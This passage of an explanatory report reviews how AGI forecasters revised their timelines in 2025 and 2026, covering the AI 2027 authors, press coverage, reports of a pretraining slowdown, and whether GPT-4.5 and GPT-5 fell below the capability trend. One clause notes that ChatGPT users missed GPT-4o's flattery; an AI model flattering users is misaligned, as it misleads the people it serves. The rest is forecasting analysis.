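| Start of 2029 | About 25% | About 15% |
| Start of 2033 | About 50% | About 45% |

He lowered his probability for the years before 2029 by ten percentage points. He moved five of those points to 2029 through 2032, raising the total for those years from 25% to 30%, and the other five to 2033 or later. He had become much more doubtful about a very early arrival but only a little more doubtful about an arrival within eight years.

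Time horizons had been growing faster than before. Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He lengthened his timeline anyway because he had thought much faster progress was quite possible. He had thought AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and made their largest training runs work well, but it fell short of that. He also suspected that part of the speed-up was a single jump when OpenAI released o3, with growth since then closer to the old average.

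He expected AI's time horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. AI would need between eight and nine more doublings to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which would take four years at that pace. Getting there by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance.

Even then it would not have automated AI research. Greenblatt thought going from month-long benchmark tasks to automating all research engineering would probably take more than a year, with a median of around two years. Automating the rest of AI research might then take another three to 18 months. AI could shorten both steps by helping with the work, but nearly everything would have to go quickly to reach full automation by the start of 2029.

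He also saw an argument in the other direction. Progress at or above the trend in 2025 made it less likely that AI would level off soon after GPT-4, which could have raised his probability for 2033. He decided that this didn't outweigh the absence of unusually fast progress.

Greenblatt's main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about acceleration. Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that time horizons would double twice as fast as the 170-day trend before AI could handle month-long tasks reliably, and Greenblatt gave 10% or 15%. Kokotajlo also expected a shorter gap between that point and automated engineering. Still, when Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 that month, he mentioned a conversation with Greenblatt and said he agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's argument.

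### Other forecasters

In July 2025 Jurkovic also lengthened his median, from about three years to about four, for AI that could do more than 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2022. He attributed much of the change to a single research result. According to FutureSearch, Lifland's median in late June was roughly 2032, so he seems to have made his two-year move in stages between April and July.

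Kokotajlo, Lifland, Jurkovic and Greenblatt all moved their forecasts later within a few months of one another, but these shouldn't count as four independent pieces of evidence. Kokotajlo based his February change on an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, made his August change after talking to Greenblatt, and used the same model as Lifland in December.

FutureSearch predicted from the start, in April 2025, that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other *AI 2027* forecasters thought, partly because companies might prefer selling products to automating their own research. In an October review, it judged that only Anthropic was focusing on using AI to speed up its own work, while OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as its video app, Sora. It treated this, and the others' later dates, as weak evidence for its view. Dan Schwarz, who wrote the review, added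 that his own timeline was shorter than his company's.

The same review discusses Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in October 2025 that making AI agents actually work would take about a decade. He described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than those he heard at San Francisco parties. The review gives no earlier forecast of his for comparison, so this one can't be counted as a lengthening.

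### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". Like the Guardian, which used almost the same headline, it compared the mode of the old forecast with the output of a model that used Lifland's inputs. The medians that the project and Lifland have since given show how much difference this mismatch made.

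| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coding, as the newspapers compared it | 2027 | Early 2030s | 3 years or more |
| Automated coding, Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | 2029 | About 1 year |
| Automated coding, Lifland's median | 2030 | 2032 | About 2 years |
| AGI, Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| AGI, Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |
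| AGI, most likely year | About 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 or 2 years |

The two coding medians slightly understate the change, because the 2025 figures are for the superhuman coder and the 2026 figures are for the Automated Coder, which is easier to achieve. Even so, the articles greatly exaggerated how far Kokotajlo, the subject of their headlines, had moved his date for automated coding. Their figure is closer to the change in Lifland's AGI date, which they weren't reporting.

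The AI Futures Project also objected that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. The Washington Post had instead compared the old most likely year with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted himself. The project accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new most likely year, and because the front page of its model showed results from Lifland's inputs, which were labelled as his but easy to mistake for Kokotajlo's. It changed the default inputs to Kokotajlo's.

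The Irish Examiner quotes Kokotajlo as saying that his group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when AI 2027 was published and had since become "a bit longer still". In the same article, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, says that many other people had moved their dates later over the past year as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were. He gives no names or dates, so his remark is evidence of a general mood but not of how far anyone's forecast moved.

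The title *AI 2027* made the confusion more likely. titotal complained that the date was nobody's median, even though the scenario was presented alongside what looked like rigorous modelling. Lifland acknowledges that the name made people focus on the year more than the authors had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the median view. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the scenario began in early 2024. It moved to 2028 before publication, but the authors kept the original date, partly because moving the whole story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting.

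## What did the 2024 reports of a pretraining slowdown say, and did they change forecasts?

Within about a week in November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg each reported that leading AI companies were getting less than they had hoped from their newest and most expensive models. The reports relied mainly on unnamed insiders. When Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he wrote that the "pretraining slowdown" had probably shaped his intuitions. He is one of very few forecasters who publicly connected a later date with the slowdown, and over the following months most of the recorded dates moved earlier.

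### The three reports

The first report was The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, about Orion, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes the article's main passages. In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he expected Orion to be significantly better than the company's last flagship model. Employees who tried it found it better, but by much less than they had hoped.

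Reuters published *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024) on 11 November. It cited Ilya Sutskever, the only prominent insider to speak under his own name. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had been one of the earliest advocates of improving models by scaling up pretraining. In the reporters' paraphrase, he said that the results had plateaued. In the direct quotations, he said only that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that everyone was looking for the next thing. He had left OpenAI earlier that year, so he may not have seen how Orion turned out. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, was also working on an alternative to scaled-up pretraining, which gave him an interest in the claim.

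Bloomberg's report came two days later and extended the story to Google and Anthropic. The South African news site TechCentral reprinted it in full.

| Claim | Report | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| Orion improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 | The Information | Some OpenAI employees who had used or tested it |
| Orion might be no better than earlier models at coding | The Information | One OpenAI employee |
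| Scaling up pretraining had stopped producing better results | Reuters | Sutskever |
| Several companies had met delays and disappointing results in trying to beat GPT-4 | Reuters | Three unnamed people |
| Orion missed OpenAI's target and did poorly on unfamiliar coding questions | Bloomberg | Two unnamed people |
| Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations | Bloomberg | Three unnamed people |
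| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus improved less than it should have, given its size and cost | Bloomberg | One unnamed person |

Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg published a benchmark score or the amount of computation used. The closest thing to a measurement was a remark about how far into its training Orion reached GPT-4's level. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) gives the figure as 20%, while *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives it as a quarter.

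The insiders were also judging Orion before it was finished. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was still putting the model through post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a company uses human feedback to improve a model's answers. OpenAI declined to comment. Google DeepMind said it was pleased with Gemini's progress. Anthropic had removed a promise of Claude 3.5 Opus from its website and described the removal as a marketing decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he still planned to release the model but wouldn't give a date.

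### Why gains shrink even when a scaling law holds

During pretraining, developers track the model's average error in predicting text, called the loss. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that the loss falls in a regular way as developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Such a regularity is called a scaling law. In its simplest form,

loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is the computation used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models.

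Suppose b is 0.05 and a model that costs $100 million to train has a loss of 2.00. Multiplying the computation by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. If the cost grows in proportion to the computation, the next three models look like this:

| Training cost | Loss | Improvement on the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.00 | – |
| $1 billion | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| $10 billion | 1.59 | 0.19 |
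| $100 billion | 1.42 | 0.17 |

Each tenfold increase in spending cuts the loss by 11%, but the first costs an extra $900 million and the last an extra $90 billion. On a graph of loss against money spent, the curve would look almost flat by the end, even if the scaling law held exactly. These costs are plausible, since Amodei had said that companies would spend $100 million on a leading model in 2024 and $100 billion in the coming years.

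The remark about Orion's training fits this pattern. If the model matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training, its total computation still had to grow fivefold. With the same exponent, that would have cut the loss by about another 8%, assuming a single training run behaves like a series of separate models. Dataconomy inferred that Orion might not beat GPT-4 by much, because the early stages of training bring the largest gains. That may have been right, but anyone who trusted the scaling law would have expected progress to slow as training went on.

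A scaling law also predicts a model's loss, not its usefulness. An 11% cut in loss might let a model write working programs for the first time, or users might not notice any difference. OpenAI's employees were judging Orion's performance on actual tasks, so they could have been disappointed even if its loss was exactly as the company had predicted.

### Other ways for a large model to disappoint

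A scaling law can also break, meaning that a large model's loss ends up higher than the curve from smaller models implies. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, researchers had tested the 2020 law on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and a 2022 revision on models of up to 16 billion, and they had no theory to explain why either should continue to hold. Amodei called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he was betting on them without being certain. In the November reports, the claim about Claude 3.5 Opus came closest to describing a broken law, but it came from one person and concerned evaluation scores, not the loss.

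A company can also run out of data. The 2022 research found that when developers quadruple the computation, they should double both the size of the model and the amount of text. At that rate, each tenfold step in the example needs about 3.2 times as much text, and going from the $100 million model to the $100 billion model takes about 32 times as much. Two people told Bloomberg that Orion was weak at coding partly because OpenAI didn't have enough code to train it on. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that OpenAI had set up a team to deal with the shortage and had trained Orion partly on text written by its own earlier models. One employee worried that this would make Orion resemble those models. A data shortage can halt progress just as a failure of the scaling law would, but a company that found good new data could resume improving its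 models.

Reuters reported that training runs used hundreds of chips at once and risked hardware failures and power shortages, and that researchers might not know how good a model was until the run ended months later. A run that fails because of hardware or power problems is expensive, but it isn't evidence about what a successful run would achieve.

No company published both a model's final loss and its own prediction of that loss, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the scaling law had failed or gains were flattening as expected. The reports are better evidence of a data shortage, because people inside OpenAI named it as a cause.

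### The dispute over a wall

Many people described the slowdown as "hitting a wall", a phrase that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, had applied to deep learning in March 2022. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than anything available when he wrote, so he was at least too early. By April 2024 he was making the narrower claim that large language models had reached diminishing returns, which the November reports supported much better than his earlier claim.

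The Decoder also reported signs of an industry-wide plateau. Free models had caught up with the expensive commercial ones over the previous 18 months, which seemed unlikely if the big companies could still turn their spending into better performance. It illustrated this with the leading models' converging scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the best models' scores would bunch together near the top even if their abilities were still diverging.

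Other critics blamed the technology itself. Platformer discusses the explanation that companies can't build superintelligence from language models alone, because the models don't understand cause and effect and struggle with multi-step reasoning. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that language models couldn't solve mathematical problems on their own and needed separate search methods to check many possible solutions. That claim now looks weak, because in May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes the model as an ordinary language model with no special training in mathematics and no mathematical software. It did work through the possible approaches one by one until only one was left, which Chollet could fairly call a kind of search, but it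 did this in its own written reasoning.

Altman replied to the reports, "There is no wall." Platformer read this as denying what the stories implied about OpenAI's future, not necessarily their individual claims. Amodei said he had seen scaling succeed often enough to believe it would probably continue, although he had only past experience to go on. Both ran companies that depended on investors' faith in further progress, and Anthropic was reportedly raising billions at the time. Platformer trusted Amodei somewhat more, because it thought many people at Anthropic would be relieved if AI slowed down.

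The stronger reply was that companies had found another way to improve their models, which was to let them think longer before answering. OpenAI had released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September, two months before the reports. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds per hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the gain may not be as large for office work. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an analysis from the European think tank CFG, similarly argued that doubts about rapid progress were premature because pretraining is only one part of developing a model.

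This second route still depended on pretraining, because OpenAI built o1 by further training a pretrained model and planned to do the same with larger ones. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever?* concluded that reasoning models made further growth in pretraining more likely, because if they sold well, companies could afford bigger data centres. Even without them, the commenter expected that by 2026 companies could train models with up to 250 times the computation of the original GPT-4.

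The best overall measures of AI progress didn't slow down afterwards. Wiblin writes that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Other ways of analysing the data show less acceleration, but he says that even the most pessimistic analysis shows AI advancing as fast in late 2025 as it ever had. This is good evidence that AI progress as a whole hadn't stalled, but it doesn't show whether pretraining had, because the index combines the effects of every kind of improvement.

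### What Claude Mythos added

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as "a striking leap" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates the jump from a graph of Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. The score rose from about 153 to about 161 in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months.

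Several observers attributed the jump to pretraining. Greenblatt expected that Anthropic had scaled up its pretraining, improved it, or both. Wiblin thinks that Anthropic trained a new model from scratch, and cites rumours that it had about five times as many parameters as the Opus models. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* notes that Mythos invented facts much less often and did much better on tests of factual recall, as one would expect from a bigger pretrained model.

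Anthropic attributed the gains to its human researchers and kept the details secret, so nobody outside the company can say how much came from pretraining. Greenblatt guessed that Mythos took around 10^27 calculations to train. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that this is about on Epoch AI's long-run trend for training computation, so computation alone may not explain a jump above the trend in capabilities.

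Anthropic's next models returned to the earlier rate of progress. Wiblin's explanation is that gains from pretraining now come in steps. Every year or two, a company trains a much larger model and gets a jump in capability, then improves that model at the usual rate until the company can afford a larger one. If he is right, people who thought in 2024 that more pretraining would no longer improve models were wrong. But Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus may still have been disappointing, because a company can overcome a shortage of data or a badly designed training run in two years.

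### What happened to the forecasts

The recorded forecasts from the months after the reports mostly moved earlier:

| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2027 (probably 2024) | October 2026 (30 December 2024) |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2032 (probably 2024) | July 2031 (start of 2025), then April 2030 (22 February 2025) |
| Lifland, AGI | 2035 (mid-2024) | 2032 (December 2024) |
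| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 (since December 2022) | 2027 (January 2025), then 2028 (February 2025) |

The December figure for weakly general AI comes from a copy of Anthony's question. The copy with the October 2027 median had fewer forecasters, so it is probably older and may date from well before November. Some of the shortening could therefore have happened before the reports. Lifland gave two reasons for moving his forecast three years earlier, and neither involved pretraining.

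These dates can't show how the reports alone would have affected forecasts, because OpenAI announced o3 in December, about six weeks after the first report. The new model impressed many forecasters, so someone could have taken the bad news about pretraining seriously and still ended up with an earlier date. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), a survey of 421 people about AI progress, can't separate the two effects either. It opened on 30 November, so it has answers from before and after o3 but none from before the reports.

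Kokotajlo's remark is the clearest evidence that the reports affected forecasts, but the effect was indirect. In the comment that the AI Futures Project quotes, he says only that the slowdown was probably why Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about benchmarks had convinced him. In January, two months after the reports, he still gave 2027 as his median. He may also have had more in mind than the November news, since OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in the same month as his remark.

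Greenblatt's August 2025 revision is a partial second case, because the very fast progress that failed to appear would have depended partly on successful large training runs. In his post for Redwood Research, he wrote that most scenarios with fully automated AI research before 2028 now seemed to need a fairly large, trend-breaking breakthrough. But he was reacting to a whole year of results, not to the reports about Orion.

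By mid-2025 at least one observer thought that forecasters had reacted too little. The forum post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that people who had shortened their timelines because pretraining kept working should lengthen them by as much if it stopped. The symmetry is exact only if the forecaster had thought success and failure equally likely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030 and is 80% sure that pretraining will keep paying off. If continued success would raise the forecast to 45%, failure has to lower it to 20%, because the two outcomes must average out to the original figure:

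(0.8 × 45%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 40%

So a forecaster who had been confident in pretraining should have changed their forecast much more in response to the bad news than to the good. The post's author admitted to relying on an impression of how believers in the slowdown had responded, not a survey. One commenter objected that pretraining only has to improve until it produces a model that can automate AI research once developers have added reinforcement learning. The author partly agreed, but still thought forecasters should move their dates much later because of the slowdown.

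The reports may also have had a delayed effect. Wiblin says that when the mood turned in the second half of 2025, forecasts moved later than they had been before reasoning models appeared. On Metaculus, the median for general AI reached November 2033 in January 2026, 16 months later than in the copy that probably dates from 2024. If forecasters had only been losing their enthusiasm for reasoning models, their dates should have returned roughly to where they were before. One possible reason they moved even later is that o1 and o3 had distracted people from the bad news about pretraining, which began to affect forecasts once those models disappointed too.

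## Were GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 below the trend, or only below expectations?

GPT-5 was about as good as the trend in AI capabilities predicted, but well below what much of the public expected. GPT-4.5, known inside OpenAI as Orion, improved about as much as its extra pretraining would suggest, but by the time it came out, small reasoning models were already better at mathematics and coding. Neither release showed that AI progress had slowed, but people who had expected faster progress had good reason to move their AGI forecasts later.

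### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 with fairly modest promises. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it OpenAI's largest and best model for chat, with broader knowledge, fewer invented facts and a better sense of what users meant. Altman described it as "giant" and "expensive" and, according to Quartz, warned people not to expect record benchmark scores. OpenAI wrote in an early version of the accompanying report that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", according to Geek News Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-4.5* (2025).

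OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model it had released four weeks earlier:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
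| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every one of these tests. It also knew far more facts than o3-mini, as expected from a model with more pretraining, but o3-mini scored more than twice as high in competition mathematics. GPT-4.5 was also extremely expensive. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the price as $75 per million tokens (chunks of text often shorter than a word) of input and $150 per million tokens of output. OpenAI wasn't sure it would keep offering the model to developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's largest model GPT-4.5 is now available for ChatGPT Plus* (2025) said the release delivered "on vibes instead of benchmarks".

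GPT-4.5's benchmark scores roughly matched or slightly exceeded the pretraining trend that tmychow estimated in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. The estimate used eight Llama 3 models, with one billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta had released within eight months of one another. Since little else differed between these models, they show roughly how benchmark scores rise with pretraining computation. tmychow then applied this relationship to the tenfold increase in computation between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

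If GPT-4.5's scores rose only as much as its extra computation alone would predict, it was a mild disappointment even as a pretrained model. Almost two years separated it from GPT-4, and OpenAI had presumably found better training methods in that time, which should have raised the scores further.

The larger disappointment was commercial. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*). He called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) adds that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build a model called GPT-5. If so, OpenAI had lowered its expectations before announcing the model, which would explain its modest promises.

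Meta had a similar experience in April 2025 with Llama 4. Its largest version, Behemoth, used more than three times as much training computation as GPT-4, and more than most of the best models released since. According to Epoch AI, it still didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models. This is bad news about Meta's methods rather than about AI in general, and it doesn't lower the trend, because the usual measures of AI progress follow the best model available.

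### What OpenAI promised for GPT-5

OpenAI made much bigger promises for GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the model as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model with high accuracy* (2025) reported that Altman called it a significant step towards AGI. According to IEEE Spectrum, he also told journalists it was like having a team of "Ph.D.-level experts in your pocket".

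An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 fell short of human-level AGI and still had important limitations in memory, autonomy and adaptability (*OpenAI launches GPT-5, not AGI but capable of generating software on demand*). But the name had raised expectations, because OpenAI had used about 100 times more training computation for each new whole-number GPT model. Many people had also been waiting for GPT-5 since late 2023.

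OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) compares the model with o3, which had been available since April:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.1% | 74.9% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| τ²-bench, airline customer service | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| τ²-bench, telecom customer service | 58.2% | 96.7% |
| FActScore, share of claims that were false (lower is better) | 23.5% | 2.8% |

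GPT-5's gains over o3 were uneven. It barely improved on science questions and did slightly worse on a test of airline customer service, but it was almost perfect on the telecom version of that test and invented far fewer facts. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and the conditions weren't identical for the two models. On SWE-bench, for example, OpenAI instructed GPT-5 to check its solutions thoroughly. The company said the same prompt hadn't helped o3.

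GPT-5 was also cheap, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Less than six months earlier, developers had paid 60 times as much for input to GPT-4.5, which scored 14 points lower on GPQA.

### Twenty-nine months or eight weeks

Whether GPT-5 looks like a big advance depends mostly on which earlier model it is compared with. The table uses Epoch AI's published index scores and the 50% time horizons in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026):

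| Measure | GPT-4 (March 2023) | A recent OpenAI model | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 148.0 (o3-pro, June 2025) | 150.0 |
| Time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 121 minutes (o3, April 2025) | 214 minutes |

On the index, GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 but only two higher than o3-pro, which had come out eight weeks earlier. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year, eight weeks of progress would be 2.3 points, so GPT-5 was about a week behind the trend. Wiblin similarly describes it as "bang on the existing capabilities trend".

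The time horizon allows a similar calculation. OpenAI released o3 113 days before GPT-5, and the horizon grew by a factor of 1.77 in between. At that pace it would double every

113 ÷ log₂(214 ÷ 121) = 137 days.

In METR's original trend, for 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. Starting from o3, that trend predicted a horizon of about 175 minutes for GPT-5, and GPT-5 exceeded that. METR later estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and at that rate GPT-5 should have reached about 290 minutes. But nobody could have known the faster rate in August 2025, because METR calculated it partly from models released after GPT-5. METR also says that the uncertainty around each model's horizon is very wide, so comparing two models can't settle which trend GPT-5 was following.

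Some journalists thought GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and New Scientist wrote that this was true on many benchmarks. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the New Scientist reporter named MMLU and the coding test HumanEval when asked for examples. On HumanEval, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-5 could gain at most 33 points, so it could not match GPT-4's 67-point gain, but it eliminated four-fifths of the remaining errors.

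Time horizons don't have a maximum score, so they make a fairer comparison. Obsolete uses METR's older estimates, which were nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon grew 33-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 27-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It therefore doubled every 6.7 months before GPT-4 and every 6.1 months after it, so progress became slightly faster. The article treats the drop from 33-fold to 27-fold as a possible slowdown, but that comparison ignores the shorter second interval.

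People didn't experience GPT-5 as a 27-fold improvement because OpenAI had already released most of that improvement in GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which all came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that models had improved more in the year to April 2025, when o3 came out, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5". If it had, the name would probably have seemed deserved, and the August release would have been an ordinary update.

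### A smaller training run than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training computation than GPT-4.5, although many people assumed it came from a gigantic training run. OpenAI has never published the exact amounts, and Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) notes that the company declined to give even GPT-4.5's size.

Epoch AI explains how a smaller run could produce a better model. Until 2024, companies typically used about 100 times more computation for pretraining than for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that they let a company cut pretraining to a tenth and get the same performance:

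| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

These sums are illustrative rather than taken from OpenAI's accounts, and they leave out experiments. OpenAI's total spending on computation for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computation overall than developing GPT-4.5.

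OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it didn't because experiments on such a large model would have taken too long, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. Altman gave another reason, a shortage of chips. He said OpenAI could have made another giant model, but many people would have wanted to use it and the company would have had to disappoint them. OpenAI therefore built something cheap enough to offer to everyone. Wildeford similarly wrote in *GPT-5* that the model was for everyday users rather than "AI elites".

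Marcus told the Financial Times that GPT-5 was a "central icon" of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling, and that the attempt hadn't worked. But GPT-5 can't show that scaling failed, because OpenAI didn't scale up the training run.

Marcus could have made a better case from GPT-4.5. It was the big training run and was probably meant to be GPT-5, but OpenAI soon shifted its focus to post-training. That decision is reasonable evidence that in 2025 another dollar of pretraining bought less than another dollar of post-training. It isn't evidence that scaling as a whole had stopped working, since OpenAI was now scaling post-training instead. Epoch AI also expected the shift to be temporary, because companies could expand post-training tenfold every four months only while it was a tiny part of the budget. Within about a year, it expected, further growth would require larger training runs again.

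### The reception in August 2025

Doubts about GPT-5 appeared on the day of its release. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quotes an AI researcher who said the model would be better than its predecessors but was a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting". *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the first reactions on X as mostly disappointed and added that some people had moved their timelines later.

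ChatGPT's users had more practical complaints. OpenAI had removed the older models, including GPT-4o and o3, and many people wanted GPT-4o back, partly because they missed its flattery. OpenAI soon restored it. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, another DeepLearning.AI article, also lists complaints about usage limits and misleading graphs in OpenAI's presentation.

The most serious fault directly affected how people judged the model. "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was several models, and a program called a router chose which one answered. The router malfunctioned at launch, and even when it worked, it could give users a much weaker model than they realised. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI, on the size of the difference. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort ranked first in an independent comparison by the company Artificial Analysis, but with minimal effort it ranked below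 GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April.

The New Yorker then asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, as saying that it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on abstract ideas like AGI. It left out his next sentence, which said that the technology was still advancing very rapidly, but added it after he complained.

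Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that people in Washington government circles who barely used AI kept asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. Two days after the model's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and called AGI overhyped. Shortly afterwards, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Obsolete attributes these events to a false story about GPT-5.

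The timing makes that plausible, but Zvi points out in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that Sacks had been making similar arguments since he joined the administration, which had been trying for months to increase sales of American chips. GPT-5 gave officials a new argument for something they already wanted to do, so their statements aren't much evidence that anyone in government changed a forecast.

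### Was the reaction an overreaction?

Zvi's title refers to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model r1. Investors and politicians panicked because China seemed to have caught up. Zvi thinks r1 was a good model but well behind the best American ones, and that it looked better than it was because a misleading cost figure of $6 million circulated widely, the free app was pleasant to use, and users could watch the model reason.

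Zvi argues that the same kinds of accident made GPT-5 look worse than it was. People believed it had cost far more than it did, and OpenAI had already delivered the most impressive gains in earlier releases. People's first experience of GPT-5 was also bad, and many judged the fast version when they should have tried the one that reasons. In the Financial Times, for example, researchers who had found GPT-5's performance "mid-tier" praised its speed and low cost, and Zvi says they were talking about the version for ordinary users.

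He accepts that OpenAI botched the release, had overhyped the model, and hadn't produced a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He also says that progress might still stall before AGI. But he considers it unreasonable to have thought in July that AGI might come soon and to feel certain in August that it wouldn't.

The measurements support Zvi's main point, because a model on the trend can't show that the trend has ended. He is less convincing about people who had hoped for something new. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said that people had expected GPT-5 to bring "something totally new" and that it hadn't. Zvi agrees, and blames the disappointment on OpenAI's choice of name and its many intermediate releases. That explains why people felt let down. But GPT-5's release in August was still real evidence against a new way to improve models, for any forecaster who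 had seriously thought in July that OpenAI might have discovered one.

### What a forecaster could have learned

How far to move a forecast after an on-trend result depends on what the forecaster expected beforehand. Imagine two forecasters who each consider three possibilities: AI progress is about to accelerate, it will continue on trend, or it is about to stall. Both think that a release as close to the trend as GPT-5 has a 70% chance of happening if the trend is going to continue, and a 20% chance in either of the other cases. They also agree about what each possibility would mean for AGI:

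| | Chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| If progress accelerates | 40% | 90% |
| If the trend continues | 10% | 70% |
| If progress stalls | 1% | 30% |

They disagree only about which possibility is likely. The first forecaster gives acceleration a 10% chance and the second gives it 50%. For the second, who also gives the trend 40% and a stall 10%, the calculation after GPT-5 is:

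- acceleration: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- trend: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- stall: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

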